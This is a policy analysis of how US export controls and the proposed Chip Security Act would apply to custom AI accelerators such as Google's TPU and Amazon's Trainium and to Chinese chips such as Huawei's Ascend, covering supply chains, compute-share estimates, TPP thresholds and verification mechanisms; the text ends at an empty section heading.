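# Governing AI accelerators that Nvidia and AMD do not make: cloud companies' own chips, Chinese chips and customer verification

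## Who designs AI chips, who runs them, and where a check can be placed

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games but suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. Neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller,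 installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

Such smuggling led researchers and lawmakers to propose checks on the chips themselves. The main bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which press reports of 4 December 2026 described as cleared for the final defense bill but not yet enacted. Most of these proposals were designed around Nvidia, a US company that sells its chips to others and supplies the software used to run them. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, and the Chinese company Huawei designs its own without US cooperation. It is much less clear who would check those chips, or on whose behalf.

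### The companies behind a chip

Several companies are involved in turning a circuit design into a trained model. The designer creates the chip's design and usually writes its firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. A manufacturer, or foundry, makes the chip. The exporter ships the chip, or a server containing it, across a border. The data-center operator installs it and keeps it running, and the cloud customer rents computing time on it, often without knowing which building it is in.

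For an Nvidia GPU in a neocloud (a cloud company that specializes in renting out accelerators), the designer, manufacturer, exporter, operator and customer are typically separate companies. Nvidia designs the GPU and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro, not Nvidia, assemble most of the servers that hold Nvidia's chips, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales. The exporter may therefore be a server maker or a distributor that Nvidia deals with only indirectly. The operator might be CoreWeave, and the customer OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that both customers rent most of their computing power.

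Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has a shorter supply chain. Google designs the architecture. Broadcom, a US chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Google installs them in its own data centers, where its teams use some and outside customers such as Anthropic rent others. A TPU may be shipped to a Google site abroad without being sold to an outside buyer. Amazon's Trainium has a similar supply chain. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon acquired, designs it with help from outside partners Marvell and Alchip.

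Huawei designs the Ascend and runs it in its own cloud. Epoch AI reports that Huawei relied on TSMC for the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and on imported memory until the United States tightened the relevant controls. An Ascend that Chinese companies make, install and rent out inside China has no exporter.

| Role | Nvidia GPU in a neocloud | TPU in a Google data center | Ascend in Huawei's cloud in China |
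|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Google, with Broadcom | Huawei |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC for earlier dies, Chinese production since |
| Exporter | Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor | Google or a supplier, if the site is abroad | None |
| Operator | CoreWeave, for example | Google | Huawei |
| Cloud customer | OpenAI, for example | Google's own teams, or a customer such as Anthropic | Companies that rent from Huawei |

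Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs are merchant chips, which the designer sells to others. The TPU and Trainium are custom chips, which a company designs, or has a partner design, mainly for its own data centers. The Ascend is a foreign-designed chip, meaning its designer is headquartered outside the United States.

These labels can overlap. Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reports that Amazon and Google have started selling their own chips to others. Once a TPU is in a customer's building, Google no longer controls the site and is in much the same position as Nvidia after a sale. A chip can also be both custom and foreign-designed. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, among Broadcom's confirmed custom-accelerator customers. It also puts Broadcom and Marvell's combined share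 of the market for co-designing such chips at roughly 95%, so two US companies help a fairly long list of designers develop their chips.

### Where the hardware is, and who is using it

Chip-level checks concern the hardware. Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to a server at a known place. Remote attestation is a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it runs. An inventory compares the chips an operator should have with the chips it does have. Metering counts the operations a chip performs. CNAS considered country-level location verification ready to implement in 2024, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, classed on-chip metering as still requiring research. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, already has counters that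 track its operations, but they are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia built them for debugging, not to withstand tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry it. For now, chip-level checks can show where a chip is and which chip it is, but reveal very little about the work it does.

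In customer verification, a cloud provider establishes who is renting its chips, who owns that customer and, under some rules, what the computing is for, much as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Ansari considers this technically straightforward for a single provider but harder across several, because a customer turned away by one can divide its work among others. Providers already have much of the supporting evidence in their billing records: chip-hours, types of accelerator, power draw and network traffic. Software trained on this kind of data has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but that was in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Billing records also don't cover companies that run their own chips on their own premises.

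Location checks and customer checks each miss problems that the other is meant to catch. A GPU in Malaysia can pass every location test while a company in Shenzhen trains a model on it over the internet. A neocloud with complete customer records can still be unaware that a smuggler diverted a shipment of chips before it arrived. BIS addressed remote use with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centers that give companies from China and other listed countries access to advanced chips.

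One clear advantage of customer verification for custom chips is that the provider can identify a customer without relying on the chip. Verification can also start with a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They don't rent out all of it, since they use a good deal themselves.

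### Why a chip-level check usually needs the designer

To check whether a particular accelerator is still in Malaysia, an official could have a server send it a message and wait for a reply. The official must be sure that the reply came from that accelerator and not another machine, so a cryptographic key inside the chip signs the reply. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that Nvidia's processors already contain such a key, according to the company's documentation. An outsider cannot readily add one to a finished chip.

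The chip also needs firmware that can receive the message and sign an answer. Designers commonly set their chips to accept only firmware that they have approved, so an outsider cannot supply this firmware alone. Somebody must then compare the signature with a record of genuine chips, which the designer normally holds. The timing servers, by contrast, can belong to almost anyone. According to Transformer, a demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud.

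So it is not surprising that CNAS described Nvidia, Intel and AMD as uniquely placed to develop these mechanisms. In the same paper, CNAS mentions that Google already uses a hardware-based method to verify remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Google may therefore have many of the necessary parts, but it built that system for its own assurance, and a regulator would need one that an outsider can consult and trust.

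When a company runs chips it designed in its own data center, it holds the keys, writes the firmware and checks the replies, even though it is also the company under inspection. Its system could still help catch a thief or a dishonest contractor. But for evidence about the company's own conduct, outsiders have to trust the company unless an independent auditor can examine how the system works.

Huawei controls the keys and firmware of its Ascend chips and has no obvious reason to give a US agency access to them.

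A merchant chip designer will not necessarily help. Transformer reports that Nvidia resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act because it worried that foreign customers would lose trust in its products. But Nvidia is a US company with a large export business, so Congress can put a legal duty on it and expect to enforce it.

### Shares of computing power by designer

How much these difficulties matter depends on how much computing power comes from designers other than Nvidia and AMD. In April to June 2026, the latest quarter available, Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped and Google for 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers all five designers for the last quarter of 2025. In the table below, the 2025 shares for every company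 but Nvidia are calculated from Voronoi's totals.

| Designer | Kind of chip | H100-equivalents shipped, Oct–Dec 2025 | Share, Oct–Dec 2025 | Share, Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Merchant | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Google | Custom | 976,000 | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| AMD | Merchant | 226,000 | 5.0% | Part of the remaining 12.1% |
| Amazon | Custom | 221,000 | 4.9% | Part of the remaining 12.1% |
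| Huawei | Foreign-designed | 132,000 | 2.9% | Part of the remaining 12.1% |

On these figures Nvidia and AMD shipped about 70% of the total in late 2025. Google alone made up most of the rest.

The figures count chips sold or delivered, weighted by performance. They do not count chips that are installed and running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the unit, the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

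Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This comparison uses peak performance from the specification sheet, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

The evidence behind these estimates varies in quality. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by estimated prices and compares the result with the company's own statements about shipments. Google does not publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's revenue, Google's probable share of it and a model of what each chip costs. For Huawei, it combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put the 2025 total at 200,000 Ascends, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI sides mostly with SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000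 H100-equivalents for the year, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Most of its intervals for other chips are wider, with upper bounds about twice the lower bounds.

Revisions can also be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 new assumptions about which TPU generations Google was buying raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%. In March, after Amazon disclosed its own figure, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Voronoi's number for Amazon seems to reflect the lower count. Epoch AI now estimates that roughly 650,000 Trainium2 chips were delivered in the second half of 2025. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, that is about 217,000 H100-equivalents a quarter.

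Nvidia does better on another Epoch AI measure, an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with very long texts. This task depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about 73% of the capacity for this work among all chips sold up to mid-2026, compared with 50% of peak computing power. The 73% is a calculated potential, and in a test with one model the newest Blackwell system reached about half its predicted speed.

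The totals also exclude Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips and those of several start-ups, which Epoch AI does not track. Epoch AI believes that everything it omits comes to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) names three Chinese designers besides Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon, as companies with a growing role in a market that Nvidia once dominated. A rule that covered only Huawei's Ascend chips would miss the chips these companies design.

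Announced deals suggest that the merchant share could shrink. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan added up the computing deals that large AI developers have announced for 2026 and later, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). Nvidia's GPUs account for 28% of that capacity and AMD's for 18%. The remaining 54% or so is to come from custom chips developed with Broadcom, from Trainium, from TPUs and, in small part, from the start-up Cerebras. These shares are based on gigawatts of electrical power, which is a poor guide to computing performance, and much of the capacity does not exist yet.

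## Working out which accelerators US export rules cover

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover accelerators based on their computing power, regardless of brand. For a chip made in a foreign factory, coverage also depends on the technology and equipment used to make it. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under ECCN 4A090. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, uses the same two classes, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A compliance officer therefore has to classify a chip before asking who must check it.

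The performance thresholds below come from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2023. BIS changed other parts of the regulations on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Neither the National Law Review's summary (2026) nor Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) mentions any change to the thresholds.

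### Computing power and chip area

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

AI models consist largely of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula contains a 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, TPP relies on the manufacturer's performance claims, so an exporter can usually calculate it without testing a chip.

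Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This figure already includes the factor of 2, so the calculation is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The regulation uses the dense figure, which doesn't assume sparsity. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The H100 has the same TPP at 8 and 16 bits, because it does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones.

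The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies with modern non-planar transistors count, which includes the logic dies of every chip discussed here. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS's October 2022 rule tested how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links. To close this loophole, BIS replaced the link-speed test with performance density in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. Without a density test, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small chips that each stayed below the TPP limit.

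| Class | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and performance density is at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and performance density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and performance density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful chips that BIS still wants to monitor. Mondaq describes a "gray zone" of chips whose export may require advance notice to BIS. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's logic dies.

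3A090.a and 3A090.b exclude chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, but only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded that limit, and Nvidia later brought out a slower version for China.

The same arithmetic works for chips that nobody sells. The table below applies it to a selection of merchant, custom and foreign-designed chips.

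| Chip | Kind | Approximate TPP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Merchant | 15,832 | Nvidia's figure: 1,979 trillion × 8 bits |
| Nvidia B200 | Merchant | 36,000 | National Law Review |
| Nvidia B300 | Merchant | 54,000 | National Law Review |
| AMD MI325X | Merchant | 20,919 | National Law Review |
| Google TPU v5e | Custom | 3,152 | Google's figure: 197 trillion × 16 bits |
| Google TPU v7 | Custom | 36,912 | Google's figure: 4,614 trillion × 8 bits |
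| Amazon Trainium2 | Custom | 10,672 | Amazon's figure: 667 trillion × 16 bits |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Custom | 20,160 | Amazon's figure: 2,520 trillion × 8 bits |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Foreign-designed | 12,000 to 12,800 | Huawei engineers and outside analysts: 750 to 800 trillion × 16 bits |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Foreign-designed | 8,000 | Huawei's rounded announcement: 1,000 trillion × 8 bits |

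The figures for the TPU v7 and Trainium2 agree with the ratios that Epoch AI uses to convert those chips into H100-equivalents. The figures for Huawei's chips are less certain, but the 910C would still be above the 4,800 threshold even if its true figure were half the estimate. The threshold is about 30% of the H100's figure.

The TPU v5e is the only chip in the table that requires the second measure. With a TPP of 3,152, it falls under 3A090.a if its logic die is no larger than about 532 mm², and under 3A090.b if it is larger. Google's public specifications do not give the die area. A buyer can open a merchant chip and measure the die, but a regulator may have to ask the designer about a chip that stays in the designer's data centers.

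TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has considerably more and faster memory than the H100 and is better at many AI tasks, yet the two have the same TPP.

### How US rules reach a chip made abroad

TSMC makes Google's TPUs in Taiwan. Even if a TPU went from there to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States, US export rules would still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

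Under this rule, a foreign-made chip in class 3A090 is "subject to the EAR" if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. The world's leading foundries all use US equipment, so a chip powerful enough for 3A090 will almost always meet one of these conditions. The designer's nationality does not matter at this step.

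The rule applies wherever the chip is going. This was in some doubt because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded that plan but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review adds that a covered chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a board or a server.

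Whether an exporter needs a license for a chip that is subject to the EAR depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. According to Legal 500, exporters now need a license for about 45 countries regardless of the recipient, with some exclusions. They also need one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The November rule added a requirement for data centers that give such companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP.

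In November, BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. But the new requirement excludes recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. Google could therefore send the TPU to its own Malaysian site without a country-based license if the exporter files monthly reports. These must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exporter would need a license to send the same TPU to a Malaysian neocloud with no US parent.

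The foreign direct product rule can also apply to Huawei's Ascend, which meets the performance threshold. TSMC used US equipment to make the earlier dies, and the Chinese foundry SMIC, which Huawei turned to afterwards, also has US equipment in its plants. A chip that a Chinese company designed, made and installed in China can therefore be subject to US export rules. Huawei has also been on BIS's Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a license to send it items subject to the EAR. If Chinese plants one day make accelerators without any of the relevant US technology or equipment, the foreign direct product rule will not apply to those chips.

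### TSMC's dies and the foundry presumption

A foundry doesn't always know enough about what it is making to apply these rules. It may receive only the layout of a die, while another company later puts several dies and memory into one package. A customer can also lie about what a die is for or who will get it.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered dies from TSMC, came under scrutiny. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

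CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. These were probably individual logic dies. An Ascend 910C contains two, so 2 million dies would be enough for at most a million 910Cs, or roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the 530,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in all of 2025, though some dies would have failed during packaging, which would lower the total.

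A January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), also requires foundries and the companies that package and test chips (OSATs) to presume that a logic chip from an advanced production process is a data-center chip in class 3A090.a. They can overcome this presumption, but the burden is on them. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) gives 31 January 2025 as the compliance date.

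The original rule provided three ways out, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) recalls. They rested on:

- **Approved designers.** BIS has vetted the company that designed the chip and put it on a public list.
- **Authorized designers.** The designer is not on that list, but it meets conditions in the regulation, including one about where it has its headquarters.
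- **Attestations about the finished chip.** Certain foundries and approved packaging companies can state that the packaged chip has too few transistors to be a leading accelerator. The basic limit is 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

BIS's first list of approved designers included Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Broadcom and Marvell, so the presumption creates few problems for Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Most of these companies' chips still fall under 3A090.a because of their specifications, but TSMC can rely on the designer's classification instead of having to prove its own.

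The attestations were more open to abuse. A Chinese company could set up a design firm in a third country, order dies from a foundry outside China and have them packaged under the faster procedure. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS cut back the procedure in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in this way. It also reports worries that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies.

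The November rule made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in two sets of countries. The first is Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and which BIS uses for various security and proliferation concerns. The second is the five countries BIS had just added for diversion risk. According to the National Law Review, the rule removed two existing ways for designers from either set to overcome the presumption. The designer itself must now generally be approved or authorized. Foundries must check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Canada would fail the headquarters test, and a Canadian company's design office in Singapore would fail the location test if that office counts as the designer.

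BIS also added a new requirement that a foundry or packaging company get a license to send a class 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. This can also affect designers from friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers can be authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partner countries, A:1 and A:5. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli company with a new AI chip faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved the company.

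Authorized status is also temporary. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, and it expected the extra time to lead to 20 more approved designers. After the new deadline, BIS says, an applicant may count as authorized for 180 days. A foundry that takes on a start-up's design in early 2027 will need to know whether the start-up applied in time and when its 180 days end.

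### The guidance of May 2025 on Ascend chips

Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys Ascend chips from a Chinese distributor. No US company is involved, and the buyer has no dealings with the foundry. BIS addressed this situation in guidance on advanced Chinese chips, which it announced on 13 May 2025.

BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, Chen reports in *Trump’s new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei’s secretive Ascend AI chips*. It soon revised the announcement, dropping that phrase and describing the guidance as a warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

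The reworded version is closer to the legal basis, a part of the EAR called General Prohibition 10. It forbids a person to buy, use, sell, finance or service an item that is subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Applied to an Ascend, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The chip meets the 3A090 thresholds.
2. The foreign direct product rule makes it subject to the EAR, because its production depended on US technology or equipment.
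3. Somebody therefore needed a license to make or transfer it for Huawei.
4. BIS thinks it likely that nobody had one, so an earlier violation probably took place.
5. A later buyer or user who knows this may commit a violation too.

The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips to which this probably applies. The National Law Review notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a buyer who has read the guidance would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the argument still depends on an earlier violation, so it would not cover a chip made and transferred under a valid license, whereas the first announcement seemed to cover every Ascend chip.

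It is less clear whether the guidance is still in force in December 2026. Neither the National Law Review nor Legal 500 lists it among the measures that the November rule rescinded, which suggests that it is but is far from proof. A company considering Ascend chips would be unwise to rely on this doubt, because General Prohibition 10 is in the regulations themselves and would still apply if BIS withdrew the guidance.

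### From a chip to a license decision

A compliance officer with an unfamiliar accelerator can work through these questions, using the rules in force since 19 November 2026:

1. **How powerful is the chip?** Calculate TPP from the dense figures, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. If TPP is at least 1,600 but below 4,800, find the die area and the market for which the maker designed the chip.
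2. **Is there an export or another transfer that the EAR cover?** A chip that stays in a US data center has not been exported. Shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, can count.
3. **If the chip is foreign-made, did US technology or equipment contribute to it?** For an accelerator in class 3A090, assume that the answer is yes unless there is good evidence otherwise.
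4. **Who designed it?** A foundry or packaging company must find out whether the designer is approved or authorized, where it is located and who ultimately owns it.
5. **Where is the chip going, to whom and for what?** Check the destination country, the recipient's ultimate parent and, for a data center, who will use the computing power.
6. **Did someone break the rules earlier in the chip's history?** If so, General Prohibition 10 may forbid buying or using it, even for a company that had nothing to do with the original violation.

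The answers show whether an export needs a license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still grant. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to send H200-class chips to China and Macau, but the H200 remained a controlled chip.

Legal coverage also does not give BIS a practical way to find a chip or stop its use. Google is based in California, so if it fails to report a TPU in Malaysia, BIS can fine it or refuse it licenses. The law may apply just as clearly to an Ascend in Shenzhen, but the designer, the operator and probably the customer are all in China, and none of them is likely to apply for a US license or admit an American inspector.

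The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more influence over a company outside China that uses Huawei's Ascend chips but also wants US products. Analysts told Chen that the May 2025 guidance was in effect forcing global technology companies to choose between Chinese and US hardware. In the November rule, BIS also threatens companies that help others evade it with Entity List designations and temporary export bans. Countries that tolerate such evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements for advanced chips. These threats matter much more to a Malaysian cloud company waiting for Nvidia GPUs than to one that has already switched to Huawei.

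Even where BIS has this influence, it must first learn of a violation. CSIS considers BIS under-resourced for this and argues for better supply chain analysis and more investigators, including some who work alongside foreign governments.

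## What the Chip Security Act would require, and of whom

The Chip Security Act is meant to help BIS learn of violations sooner. It would require the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to make companies show that the accelerators they send abroad have not ended up in China or another restricted country.

The Act is not yet law. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the day before. Eastland's unnamed sources said the Act had undergone "minimal changes", but negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

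The clauses discussed below come from the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June (the "June amendment"). Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor in the House, proposed adding it to the House defense bill. The House passed that bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after agreeing to consider 320 amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives these figures but does not list the amendments, so neither it nor the vote shows whether the House adopted Huizenga's.

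The Senate has its own version, which a 15 July news item from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Tech* (2026), describes only as requiring businesses to track their AI chips abroad. Lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The final text may therefore differ from the June amendment in ways that matter for this report.

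### From location checks to a choice of methods

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. It would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Huizenga introduced a House version a week later.

The requirement loosened in stages. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, changed the deadline to one year and required chips only to be "secured by" a mechanism, rather than "outfitted with" one. An August 2025 amendment, also posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". By 26 March 2026, location verification had become optional. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee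 action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The June amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- **Audits or inventories.** Someone periodically checks the chips on site, at the destination that Commerce approved for them.
- **Operator attestation.** A company periodically confirms that it can account for all of its chips. It must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company or be an organization that Commerce considers reliable.
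- **Location verification.** The chip answers messages from a trusted server at a known place, using secure software or firmware.
- **Anything else that works.** Commerce can accept another mechanism, or a combination, if it can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

This change matters for custom chips because location verification normally needs the chip designer's help, while an auditor can count TPUs as easily as GPUs. Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", which describes the 2025 bill better than the June amendment.

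| | Senate bill, May 2025 | June amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism of any of the four kinds, as Commerce decides |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | License holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be |
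| Information for Commerce's records | From license holders | From anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, security, distribution or export |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The reporting duty became optional late. The March 2026 version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required Commerce to include it in the final rule. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, mainly objects that the audits need only be "periodic", and she is right that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. She would prefer random or short-notice inspections, as in nuclear arms control. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial in favor of the bill, describes a criminal case whose defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in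 a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An auditor who only counted boxes and read labels would probably have missed this.

The June amendment also narrows what a mechanism must detect. The 2025 bill would have required a license holder to report a chip that was anywhere other than the place named in the license application. The amended requirement covers only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce selects. A mechanism could therefore meet the requirement without detecting that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to Thailand, unless Commerce added Thailand to the list. It also would not need to detect a Chinese company using the chip over the internet, although Commerce must consider illegal access in an initial study.

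If the president signs the defense bill in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose regulations by September and issue a final rule by December. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to complete a study of stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them. Rehman objects to this pace too, although Commerce could act before each deadline.

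Commerce would also have considerable control over how strict the first rule is. The March version of the bill required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report. The mechanisms must also use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so the first rule could not rely on technology that companies develop in 2027.

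### Which chips the Act would cover

The June amendment covers export classes 3A090 and 4A090, as well as related classes whose numbers end in ".z". BIS uses the ".z" classes for products it controls for another reason, such as encryption, that are also powerful enough to count as advanced AI hardware.

It then adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The 2025 bill had a narrower version of this phrase that applied to classification numbers, so the Act would still have covered AI chips if BIS had moved them to a new class. The June amendment applies the phrase to the products themselves, which makes it harder for a designer to avoid coverage through an unusual architecture or a new name. Commerce might use the phrase to cover a chip slightly below the 3A090 thresholds, although the designer could object that Congress chose those classes deliberately.

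Three kinds of product are excluded:

- chips and other products not designed or marketed for data centers;
- "microprocessor microcircuits", such as central processing units (CPUs), that are not "graphics processing units or similar products";
- chips that mainly route traffic across a network.

This exclusion has no performance limit, unlike the data-center exclusion in the export regulations. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card therefore needs an export license for China but would not need a chip security mechanism under the Act.

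Google would probably have a weak case if it argued that a TPU is a microprocessor and not a "similar product" to a GPU, though the June amendment does not define "similar". The amendment's example of a microprocessor is a CPU, which runs general programs. A TPU is built for the matrix arithmetic of AI and is controlled by a separate CPU, so it may not be a microprocessor in this sense. Even if it is one, it does much the same job as a data-center GPU. BIS's note to class 3A090 already lists both tensor processing units and graphics processing units as examples of what the class covers. The same reasoning applies to Amazon's Trainium. Commerce could remove any doubt by naming these chips in its rule.

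### Who would have to act

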